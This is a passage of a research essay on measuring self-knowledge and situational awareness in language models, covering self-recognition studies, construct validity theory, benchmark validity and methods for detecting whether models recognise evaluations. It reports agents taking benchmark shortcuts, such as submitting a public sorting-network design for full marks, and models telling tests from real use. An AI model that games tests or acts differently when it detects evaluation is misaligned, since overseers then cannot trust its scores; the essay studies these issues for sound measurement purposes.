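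At least some models can probably recognise their own writing by something other than its quality. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models and found that results depended heavily on the kind of text and how they presented it. When models compared pairs of texts, how often a model preferred its own writing accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised it, depending on the subject matter. The researchers then estimated how well each model would recognise its writing when paired with a rival that people's votes rated equally strong. In one format, 17 of 23 model configurations still scored clearly above chance.

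Familiarity could explain part of the remainder. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text overall, based on the probabilities it gives to the tokens. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses perplexity as a simple baseline for distinguishing a model's summaries from human ones. A program could compute it and label every text below a threshold as the model's own.

At least one model does something more complicated than the perplexity program. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written various short summaries. The model gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. It also correctly denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which the perplexity program would have claimed because the model has memorised them and finds them very unsurprising.

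G. also had the model write summaries in character as a librarian and as a pirate. The ordinary assistant gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries, but only 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. The same weights wrote both, so the low probability for the pirate's summaries is a mistake if "its own" means whatever those weights produced. It is arguably right if the relevant self is the assistant character that developers create through fine-tuning. G. calls the ability "Assistant-recognition". A tester has to choose between these two definitions of self before marking the answers.

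Within a conversation, models can identify their own messages more easily, because chat software labels each one with its author's role. *A Turing Test for Self-Awareness* (2024) argues that a model which reads these labels hasn't recognised itself. In small trials that controlled for the labels, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably identify which speaker they had been. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked for an internal mark and found that 13 of 25 models set their own messages apart in their hidden states. The paper distinguishes having such a mark from being able to recognise a message as one's own. This distinction matters because an email program also marks the messages it has sent.

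*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives a further reason to distinguish marking from reporting. Models implicitly registered when a text was their own, and their next-token predictions became more confident. They could also report when someone else had written the start of their response, but through a different mechanism.

### Passing by imitation

A thermometer passes a test because the test requires very little. A large language model might pass a much harder one because it has learned from human writing what a self-aware speaker would say. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, which they raised about sentience, the capacity to feel. When a crab guards an injured claw, this may be evidence of pain, partly because the crab can't have learned the behavior from written descriptions of animals in pain. A language model's reports of pain are weaker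 evidence because its training text contains many such descriptions.

Making the interview longer or more personal will defeat a short program, but it may not defeat a model that imitates human writing, because people have written so much about their inner lives. Asking about facts that were not in the training text is more promising. Shenoy and colleagues did this by planting a habit in a model, and Lindsey did it by choosing which concept to inject. Human writing could teach a model how to describe a habit or an intrusive thought, but not which one the experimenter had picked.

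Block's lookup table is an extreme case of imitation, since people thought of all its sensible replies in advance. But imitation doesn't prove that nothing else is going on. Children also learn to talk about their feelings by copying adults, and most of them come to describe feelings they really have.

### Replies to the counterexamples

McCarthy would probably reject the premise that P lacks self-knowledge. He held that self-awareness "is continuous with other forms of awareness", and that being aware of being hot is similar to being aware that the room is hot. On this view, a thermometer might have a tiny amount of self-knowledge and a person a great deal. Many researchers think about animals in a similar way. *Robot in the mirror* cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who opposes a "Big Bang" theory in which some species have self-awareness and the rest have none.

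The view that self-knowledge comes in degrees is reasonable, but it makes passing a test much less interesting. If a refrigerator has some self-knowledge, nobody should be impressed that a language model has some too. A safety researcher would want to know how much the model has, and a three-question test on which `selfcheck` gets full marks can't measure that. Anyone who holds this view needs a scale that places the refrigerator near the bottom.

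Another reply is to strengthen D. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, a summary of a 2004 meeting organised by the Pentagon's research agency, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri note that many machines already monitor their batteries or memory. They reserve "explicit self-awareness" for a system with a full model of itself that its general reasoning can use. They borrow McCarthy's example of a self-aware swimming robot, which, unlike a fish, could review its past swimming while at rest in order to swim better next time. McCarthy's notes include a simpler case, a machine that knows it may not notice a low battery because a sensor is broken.

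These definitions exclude the thermometer and the quine, and they seem closer to what people mean by self-knowledge. But a tester has to turn "a full model of itself" into a procedure, and someone may then write a program that passes. The easier an operational definition is to apply, the easier it may be to write a program that meets it.

The remaining reply is that the whole argument is correct but less important than it seems, because we can learn nothing about how a chimpanzee comes to touch a dot from how a pigeon learned to peck at one. Epstein makes a related point about computer models of the mind. A programmer can write infinitely many programs that do the same job, so two systems may behave alike for different reasons.

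A language model might pass a test of self-awareness by a better route than a threshold rule does, which is a good reason not to dismiss language models because of what the rule can do. But anyone who makes this argument has granted that passing is not sufficient for self-awareness. If a model does use a better route, there should be some evidence of it besides the pass itself.

A test of self-awareness can also be too strict. To exclude trivial programs, a tester might require complete and accurate information about one's internal state. The quine nearly meets that requirement, at least for its own text, but people fall far short of it. McCarthy pointed out that nobody can observe the state of their own brain at a basic level. Requiring correct explanations of one's own behaviour would also exclude many people. Singh and colleagues cite classic research in which people made up explanations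 for what they had done.

A test can also be too strict because it uses the wrong medium. Dogs fail the mirror test, but they rely mainly on smell. *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?* (Pascal, 2026) describes how the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz let dogs sniff their own scent, both plain and mixed with aniseed oil, and found that they were much more interested in the altered scent. Pascal tried something similar with Gemma 4, secretly changing every "g" in its replies to "sg" during a chat about James Bond films. Gemma did not mention the change for two turns, then remarked on it in its reasoning. This evidence is anecdotal, and a spellchecker would have flagged the misspellings immediately.

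Tests of text recognition may be unfair in a similar way. *A Turing Test for Self-Awareness* suggests that people could easily pick out their own messages from a chat with the names removed, because they would remember writing them. A language model usually has no memory of other conversations, so it has to judge by style and content alone. People might not do well at that, especially if the other texts were by writers who had read all the same books. A program that saved everything it wrote and searched the archive would get a perfect score.

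### Writing the simplest program that passes

Before trusting a test, a researcher should write the simplest program that passes it, and then state what the test would have to add to exclude that program. For a test in which a model sees two texts and picks its own, the program might be:

```python
def pick_own(text_a, text_b):
    return max(text_a, text_b, key=quality)
```

Here `quality` is any function that rates writing. If the tested model usually writes better than its rivals, this program will do well. To rule it out, the test needs pairs of equally good texts. St. Amand and colleagues tried to approximate this by comparing only models with nearly equal ratings. Some models still scored above chance, but too few samples remained to draw a firm conclusion.

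The next program to try would use perplexity instead of quality, and the test could exclude it by adding famous texts that the model has memorised. Another check is to replace the model with an equally capable one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) did this for models' related tendency to favour their own answers when they act as judges. On a set of mathematics problems, the apparent favouritism fell by nearly 99% on average, so almost none of it depended on whose answer it was. On a broad multiple-choice exam, however, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

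A researcher could go on like this for a long time. They could sensibly stop when the simplest program that still passes is so sophisticated that people disagree about whether it has self-knowledge, or when people start to fail the test. It is worth giving people the test at every step to see whether they still pass.

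## Construct validity: what makes a score evidence of a capability

A researcher who keeps redesigning a test to exclude simple programs is still working on a single test. Psychologists developed another way to defend their tests of attributes like anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained that a tester works out what else should be true of people who have the attribute, then checks whether it is true of people with high scores.

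Some tests don't need construct validity. An employer can use a block-arranging test if its scores predict how well people do the job, even if the employer doesn't care whether they can arrange blocks. Someone who wants to measure anxiety has no such outcome to compare the scores with. A psychiatrist's opinion can't serve as one, because it is also an imperfect measurement. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. AI researchers have the same problem, because nobody can look up which models have self-knowledge.

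### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a hypothetical questionnaire, test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Test X might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also hate to fail.

More results can help settle this. Suppose test X also correlates 0.45 with how tense students seem to their fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks affect their thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and that it has almost no correlation with their career aims or social class. Anxiety would explain these results much better than ambition.

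Cronbach and Meehl call the laws behind such predictions a nomological network. Some of these laws connect two observable things, such as sweating over one exam and sweating over another. Others connect a construct to something observable or to another construct. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so psychologists learn what anxiety is by discovering more laws about it. Bridgman needed a separate concept for each measurement procedure, but a network can connect several procedures to one construct. For example, physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a room in completely different ways, but one theory connects both procedures to the same quantity.

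Confirmed predictions support a test more when they have little in common. Psychologists built one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. They later found that hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and that professional actors also scored high. It would be hard to describe behaviour that both groups share, but clinicians who knew the scale could predict both results from a rough theory of the trait.

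When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be flawed. For example, Binder and colleagues found that training models to predict their own behaviour did not help them coordinate with copies of themselves. Perhaps the prediction test doesn't measure self-knowledge, self-knowledge is several separate abilities, or the coordination task was unsuitable. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to revise either the test or the theory, but the researcher then has to collect new data, because otherwise anyone could explain away any failed prediction.

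Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations for construct validation, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### What a trivial program gets wrong

The `selfcheck` program printed its version correctly. If the program knew its version, a tester might also expect it to give the same answer to a question in Spanish, correct a user who calls it version 3.0, and deny having features that only arrived in version 2.0. The tester might also expect it to give the new number after an update, even if the programmer forgot to edit the line that says `VERSION = "1.0"`. The program does none of these things, because it doesn't read questions and only prints the number in that line.

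Each extra prediction makes a lucky pass less likely. In the earlier example, a single pass tripled the odds of self-knowledge. If four tests are each that informative, and their results are otherwise independent, passing all four multiplies the odds by 3⁴, or 81. A tester who started at even odds would end up almost 99% confident. But if one line in the system prompt is enough for a model to pass all four, the odds only triple.

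A programmer who has seen the predictions can write a line of code to satisfy each one, so it is wise to withhold some until the program is finished. Withholding predictions is less of an obstacle for a large language model, which could satisfy many of them by imitation unless they concern facts that the experimenter has just created.

Psychologists have mistaken a general ability for a specific one before. Many studies defined empathy as the ability to observe a stranger briefly and then predict how they would fill in a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on how the judge tended to perceive people in general, and so weren't evidence of sensitivity to a particular person. A judge who knew how people typically answer could do well without noticing anything about the stranger. *Strangers to Themselves* found much the same in language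 models' predictions about themselves.

This requires a theory definite enough to make predictions and accepted by other researchers. If one psychologist means only physical assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can support a test for one and count against it for the other. Denny Borsboom jokes in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that what psychologists call a nomological network is usually "nomological sketchwork". Theories of self-knowledge in AI are probably even sketchier, since researchers don't agree on whether "situational awareness" includes knowing which model one is. When a theory is vague, it makes few firm predictions that a trivial program could fail.

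### Five sources of evidence

American testers share a guide to this kind of evidence, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists have published it jointly since 1966. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee that would revise the 2014 edition.

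The *Standards* treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a test can be valid for one purpose but not another. Evidence of validity can come from five sources, all of which also apply to tests of self-knowledge. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) explains these sources with examples from schools and surveys.

Evidence from a test's content concerns whether its questions cover the construct. Expert teachers rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how well each question in a reading test for adults measured its objective. About 73% of the questions had a median rating of at least 4, and the others needed revision or removal. Experts could rate a test of situational awareness this way. They would probably object if every question was about the model's name and maker and none was about whether the conversation was a test.

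Testers can also study response processes, meaning how people arrive at their answers. Interviews about a quality-of-life survey showed that Spanish and Dutch participants had different understandings of a question about the importance of family. The Spanish word *familia* includes more distant relatives, while the Dutch *gezin* covers only the nuclear family, so their answers weren't comparable. If a model gives its version correctly, a tester could put a false version in the system prompt and ask again. A model that repeats the false version probably took its earlier answer from the prompt too. Asking the model how it answered would be less useful than interviewing a person, because its explanation would be another self-report, and the tester doesn't yet know whether its self-reports are accurate.

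A test's internal structure is how its questions relate to one another. Cronbach and Meehl mention a reasoning test whose scores also depended heavily on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true", regardless of content. On a yes-or-no test of self-knowledge, a tester could check whether models that do well on questions about their memory also do well on questions about their identity. If this holds only when the correct answer to both is "yes", the score probably reflects a habit of agreeing.

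For test X, Cronbach and Meehl used evidence from relations to other variables. In one study that Sireci and Benítez describe, 178 students took two different reading tests and two different maths tests. The two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and the two maths scores at 0.67, but reading scores correlated with maths scores at only 0.45 to 0.50. The higher correlations, between tests of the same subject, are convergent evidence, and the lower ones, between tests of different subjects, are discriminant evidence. Similarly, if a test measures whether a model knows when it is right, the test score should predict how well the model chooses questions to skip when wrong answers lose points. The score should be less closely related to how many facts the model knows.

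The remaining source is the consequences of using the test. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity includes the social consequences of how people use scores. Sireci and Benítez agree, but acknowledge that other experts care only about whether a test measures what it should. Suppose a company refuses to release any model with a low self-knowledge score, so its developers train models on similar questions. If the models become fluent at describing themselves but no more accurate about anything that wasn't in the training, users may trust them more for no good reason. Even someone who ignores consequences should worry about this. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that if coaching improves a child's test results but not the child's schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

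### Separating an ability from the test format

Two tests may agree because they measure the same ability or because they have the same format. To distinguish these explanations, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

Suppose a researcher wants to measure whether models recognise a test and whether they notice a change to their hidden states. In the multiple-choice format, a model picks a description of what is happening from four options. In the behavioural format, it chooses between two actions, one of which earns more points if it is being tested or if someone has changed its hidden states. The researcher gives all four tests to a group of models and gets these correlations, which are invented:

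| | Test, multiple choice | Change, multiple choice | Test, behavioural | Change, behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, multiple choice | (0.75) | | | |
| Change, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.75) | | |
| Test, behavioural | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Change, behavioural | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely each test agrees with a repetition of itself.

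Campbell and Fiske would first look at the correlation between two measures of the same trait by different methods. Here it is 0.25, which is weak convergent evidence. It should also be higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method, and it barely is, at 0.25 to 0.20. Finally, it should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. It fails this badly, because 0.25 is far below 0.70. (Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to have the same pattern of correlations under every method, but with only two traits there is no pattern to compare.)

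A little algebra shows how much the format matters. Assume that each score is the sum of four independent parts: something common to all the tests, the particular ability, the format, and random error. Let g, a, f and e be the proportions of the variation in scores that come from each. The correlation between two scores is then the total of the proportions they share:

> different ability, different format: g = 0.20
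>
> same ability, different format: g + a = 0.25
>
> different ability, same format: g + f = 0.70
>
> the same test twice: g + a + f = 0.75

So the particular ability (a) accounts for 0.05 of the variation, the format (f) for 0.50, and e, which makes up the rest, for 0.25. The common part (g) could be general intelligence, but it could also come from overlap between the two formats or between the two abilities.

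A researcher who had used only multiple choice might have taken the correlation of 0.70 as evidence of a general faculty of self-awareness. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which researchers could have made the same mistake. When interviewers measured people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses, the two had a correlation of 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the study also measured both attitudes with a checklist of traits, and the interview and checklist measures of people's attitudes to their bosses had a correlation of −0.10.

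Real results are often as bad as the invented ones. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, pupils' ratings of each other's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske found such results typical, and thought most psychologists would be surprised by how poor the evidence for their tests was.

### Does the attribute cause the score?

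In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

The difference matters when two attributes are correlated. Suppose that, in some group of models, the ones with the most self-knowledge also know the most geography. A geography quiz would then predict whatever self-knowledge predicts, but it wouldn't measure self-knowledge, because giving a model more self-knowledge wouldn't improve its geography. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl could reply that the network includes experiments, such as teaching one of the models more geography and seeing whether the other predictions still hold. This reply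 seems right, and it makes the two views closer in practice than they sound.

The condition that the attribute exists is harder to check. Borsboom's dissertation explains that realists take a word like "intelligence" to refer to something that exists whether or not anyone measures it. On the network view, the word can be meaningful even if no such thing exists. Nobody knows whether "introspection" refers to one thing inside a language model, several things or nothing. A researcher who follows Cronbach and Meehl can adopt the concept provisionally and test its predictions. On the causal view, the test may already be invalid, and the researcher may not yet be able to tell.

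On Cronbach and Meehl's view, the designer of a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) would publish a list of what the score should and shouldn't predict, then check enough of those predictions to make other explanations of the score unlikely. On Borsboom and colleagues' view, the designer would say what in the model the score is supposed to depend on, change it, and show that the score changes as a result.

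AI researchers can do that second job much more directly than psychologists, because they can edit a model's hidden states. But a causal link is not enough. The actual memory use of `selfcheck` causes its report, so by the causal definition the report is a valid measurement of memory use, but it doesn't follow that the report measures self-knowledge. Likewise, when the threshold rule reports that someone has altered a model's activations, a real increase in the norm causes the report. Researchers still need a theory of which causes count as self-knowledge, and they are likely to test it with a network of predictions.

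### How AI benchmarks measure up

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of how well AI researchers handle these questions. The team began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. The experts then recorded what each benchmark was described as measuring, its tasks and scoring method, and the article's conclusions.

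Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The experts' judgements were imprecise, since agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies published on their own, and it predates most of the recent work on self-knowledge.

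Bean and colleagues turn these findings into eight recommendations. Designers should:

1. define what they want to measure;
2. measure only that;
3. choose tasks that represent it fairly;
4. acknowledge the limits of any material they reuse;
5. prepare for test questions to leak into training data;
6. use statistics to compare models;
7. analyse the models' errors;
8. justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

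When people disagree about a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what doesn't count, such as repeating memorised answers in a test of reasoning. The designer of a self-knowledge test could rule out repeating the system prompt.

They apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. But the problems also require reading comprehension, and models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. To interpret the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general, the designers would need to say more about how it relates to such reasoning.

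Even a well-designed benchmark can become less informative as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. Saturation also makes validation harder. If the best models all score between 96% and 98%, the differences may be mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate with other measures of the same capability.

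Models that can use files and the internet have more ways to get a misleading score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks for such models. They looked for cases where the test made a shortcut available, the model used it, and the model received credit for it. One task was to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best design was already public. The model submitted it with no sign of searching for a design itself, and received full marks.

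Shao and colleagues found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of runs on a benchmark called Frontier Science and 66.7% of tasks on another, AutoLab. They measure the damage as

> G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. In the cases where they could make this comparison, G was between 0.45 and 1.00. These figures don't describe a typical run, but the sorting task's full mark was 1.0, so gaps of this size can account for most or all of a score.

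A self-knowledge test could have the same problem. Suppose a model can read the files on the computer where it is running, and one of them contains its version. If it gives its version correctly 95% of the time with the file and 30% without it, G is 0.65. Whether this counts as inflation depends on the construct. Reading the file is a shortcut if the designer wants to measure what the model recalls from training, but a valid method if the designer wants to measure whether the model can find information about itself.

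### Can psychologists' methods work on machines?

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people, and their methods may not work as well for AI, partly because there are few models to study. In a group of 30 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.56, so the true value could easily be zero. Models are often related, and if the 30 are close variants of six base models, they may provide little more information than six models would. The interval for six runs from about −0.70 to 0.88.

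Researchers can get around this by experimenting on one model many times. Cronbach and Meehl similarly recommend that, when differences between people are hard to measure independently, the experimenter create a difference within the same person and check whether the test detects it. This method suits language models because the experimenter can restart a model in the same state and change only one thing. However, the conclusions may apply only to that model, so researchers have to repeat the work on its successor.

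A bigger worry is that more capable models may do better on almost any test. If two self-knowledge tests each correlate at 0.8 with general ability, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other even if they share nothing else, which would look like strong convergent evidence. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1930s with a test of social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske compare three of its parts with three parts of a test of general mental alertness. The social parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no higher than they did with different parts of the alertness test. The test therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

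Self-knowledge may require general ability, so general ability is not necessarily a contaminant. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, if someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. Without that definition, the calculation doesn't apply. Researchers should therefore say in advance how closely self-knowledge and general ability ought to be related. To be useful, a self-knowledge score should also predict something that general ability doesn't, which psychologists call incremental validity.

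Tests designed for humans may also measure something different when a model takes them. Bean and colleagues point out that a maths exam for people without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers. Human exams also seldom repeat a question in different words, because a person who can answer one version can usually answer the other. Language models, however, can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

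Questionnaires about oneself are likely to transfer even less well. Sireci and Benítez describe an international survey of students with the item "I like reading about science". The Spanish version mentioned books, and this was one of several differences that led experts to advise against comparing Spanish and American students on those scales. If translation can make answers about reading hard to compare, it is risky to assume that "I notice when my mood changes" measures the same thing in a student and in a language model trained on thousands of such questionnaires. Psychologists can check a person's answer against a diary or reports from friends. A researcher who gives the item to a model has to find something else for the answer to predict, and may discover that it predicts only the model's answers to similar items.

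## Situational awareness: knowing what one is and whether one is being tested

Situational awareness combines a model's stored facts about itself, such as who made it, with recognition of its present circumstances, such as being tested, and the use of either in deciding what to do. Unlike a model's reports of its mood, its answers about its situation can be checked against known facts, because its developer knows which model it is and a tester knows whether a conversation is a test. This is one reason researchers ask so many questions of this kind.

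A trivial program can do all of this. It can copy its name from the system prompt, print "I am a large language model" because a programmer typed that in, and recognise a test by looking for the word "benchmark". It can even act on the information. If a tester writes, "Answer in French if you are an Anthropic model and in English otherwise", the program can search the system prompt for "Anthropic" and choose the language accordingly.

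The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to test all of this at once. Its seven categories of task test, among other things, whether a model knows facts about itself, recognises its own text, and can tell evaluation from deployment (real use). Laine and colleagues tested 16 models, and even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below a human baseline on some tasks. Scores on a general-knowledge exam only partly predicted scores on the dataset, and chatbots did better on the dataset than the models they were built from, but not on general knowledge. This is some evidence that the dataset measures more than general ability, though the chatbots may have done better partly because fine-tuning teaches them the standard things to say about themselves.

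One subset of the dataset asks whether a model is currently under its developers' oversight. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 400 of these questions to open-weight models. The right answer is "yes" for half of them, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, did nearly that until the researchers added an instruction to show its reasoning and use a particular data format. Its accuracy then rose by 98 percentage points on the deployment questions and fell by 75.5 points on the evaluation questions, so it must have switched from mostly "yes" to mostly "no". It switched even though the added text included a statement that its reasoning "will be evaluated", which should have made "yes" more likely. Its overall accuracy rose by 11 points, which could be mistaken for an improvement in awareness.

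Gentler changes mattered too. When Nayan and colleagues merely paraphrased the questions in neutral language, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate.

### Which model am I?

Models sometimes get even their maker wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that DeepSeek V3 claims to be ChatGPT, Kimi K2.5 has introduced itself as Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has claimed to be ChatGPT when asked in Chinese. The hosting service may also affect how a model identifies itself. *Who do LLMs self identify as* found that Claude Opus 4.8 identified itself at a significantly different rate through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's, but Sonnet 4.6 did not.

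The way a model describes its nature can also depend on how its input is formatted. Chat software uses a chat template, which puts markers around each message to show who wrote it. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight small open models about themselves with and without the template. The models produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases like "I feel" when the template was present. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the hidden states that controlled the disclaimers. Adding this direction without the template brought the disclaimers back, while adding a random direction of the same size had little effect.

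Maczan concludes that nobody should take a model's self-description literally. That seems right for "I feel", since removing a formatting template is unlikely to give a model feelings. But "I'm an AI" is true with or without the template. The experiment shows that the template affects whether a model says it is an AI, but leaves open whether the model has that information when it doesn't say so.

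Variengien let each model make several guesses about its identity, with a probability for each, and found that models without a system prompt could identify their family but not their version. Bai and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier.

A developer can choose a version name after most of the training is over, so a model that can't give its version name doesn't necessarily lack some power of self-examination. A person who had never heard their own name wouldn't know it either, however self-aware they were. A correct answer is usually evidence that somebody told the model.

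A model might also infer its version. Variengien gave models access to the web and a coding environment to test their own capabilities, and their views of themselves barely changed. Most of the changes came from finding their training cutoff, the date when their training data end, and assuming that they must be a model released after it. This inference is sensible, but anyone with the cutoff date and a list of past releases could make it. A tester could set an outside-observer baseline by giving another model the same two facts, then check whether the tested model does better. Models released out of the developer's usual order would be especially useful, because the guess from the release pattern would be wrong.

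Variengien's models rated themselves on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models rated themselves too low. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it as one of the two models at the top. Variengien suspects that models form a picture of themselves from what people wrote about earlier AI systems, and remember little about the millions of hard tasks they solved in training.

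This explanation is plausible, but a model could know what it can do and still not know how the index converts that into a number. Asking whether it could finish a specific task would avoid the problem. By some standards, low estimates also aren't absurd. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee. Variengien calls the findings "quick experimental results", and they would be more informative if people who knew the same public facts had also been asked to make the estimates.

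### Telling a test from real use

Measuring evaluation awareness requires examples of both tests and real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first systematic measurement of the ability.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a model gives each transcript a score for how much it resembles an evaluation, and a researcher picks one evaluation and one deployment transcript at random. Then

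> AUROC = P(evaluation scores higher) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best of the nine models Needham and colleagues tested scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that people scored about 0.92 overall.

People's high score on this task is a reason to doubt that it measures self-knowledge. They had no access to any model's hidden states, and nobody was testing them in the conversations they read. They did well by reading carefully and knowing what tests look like. A model can do the same with a record of another model's conversation. To have self-knowledge, it would need to recognise a test while taking part in it and connect that recognition to its own situation.

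Li and colleagues updated the method with 413 evaluation and 333 deployment transcripts. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model on a separate sample. If K is the number of questions and vₖ is 1 when the answer to question k indicates an evaluation and 0 when it doesn't, the transcript's score is

> P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

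Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Newer models from each of the big American companies did better than older ones.

The wording of a question could reverse a model's answer. On two benchmarks of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never indicated an evaluation when asked about the motivation for the conversation, but usually did when asked about the conversation's origin. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can contain tasks that people need done. Bridgman would have wanted separate names for what the two questions measure until someone showed that their results agreed.

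Li and colleagues also found that scores depended on which model had written the transcript. Six models judged real conversations involving each of the six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have made no difference because all the conversations were real. Replacing up to the last nine messages with another model's didn't remove the effect. If a collection has many Claude conversations among its deployment transcripts and few among its evaluations, a model could score above chance by recognising Claude's style.

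A better comparison uses real work from the setting where the test is meant to apply. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used records of its own staff coding with Claude. This let it separate the effect of an unusual task from that of an unusual computing environment. A model that notices only a fake file system might miss a test that runs on a real one.

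### When a test merely looks like a test

Benchmarks often have numbered problems or four answer options, while real users write things like "hey can you fix this". A text classifier could learn to tell the two apart without any concept of testing. Devbunova examined whether probes of a model's hidden states also detect these differences in format rather than whether the model recognizes a test.

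Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the ordinary way, using benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and users' messages, matched for length, as examples of deployment. Another model then rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. For evaluation prompts that looked casual, Devbunova used opening lines from a dataset of dialogues. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer indicated whether a prompt was an evaluation. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

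| Prompt | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary probe had learned to detect a layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it.

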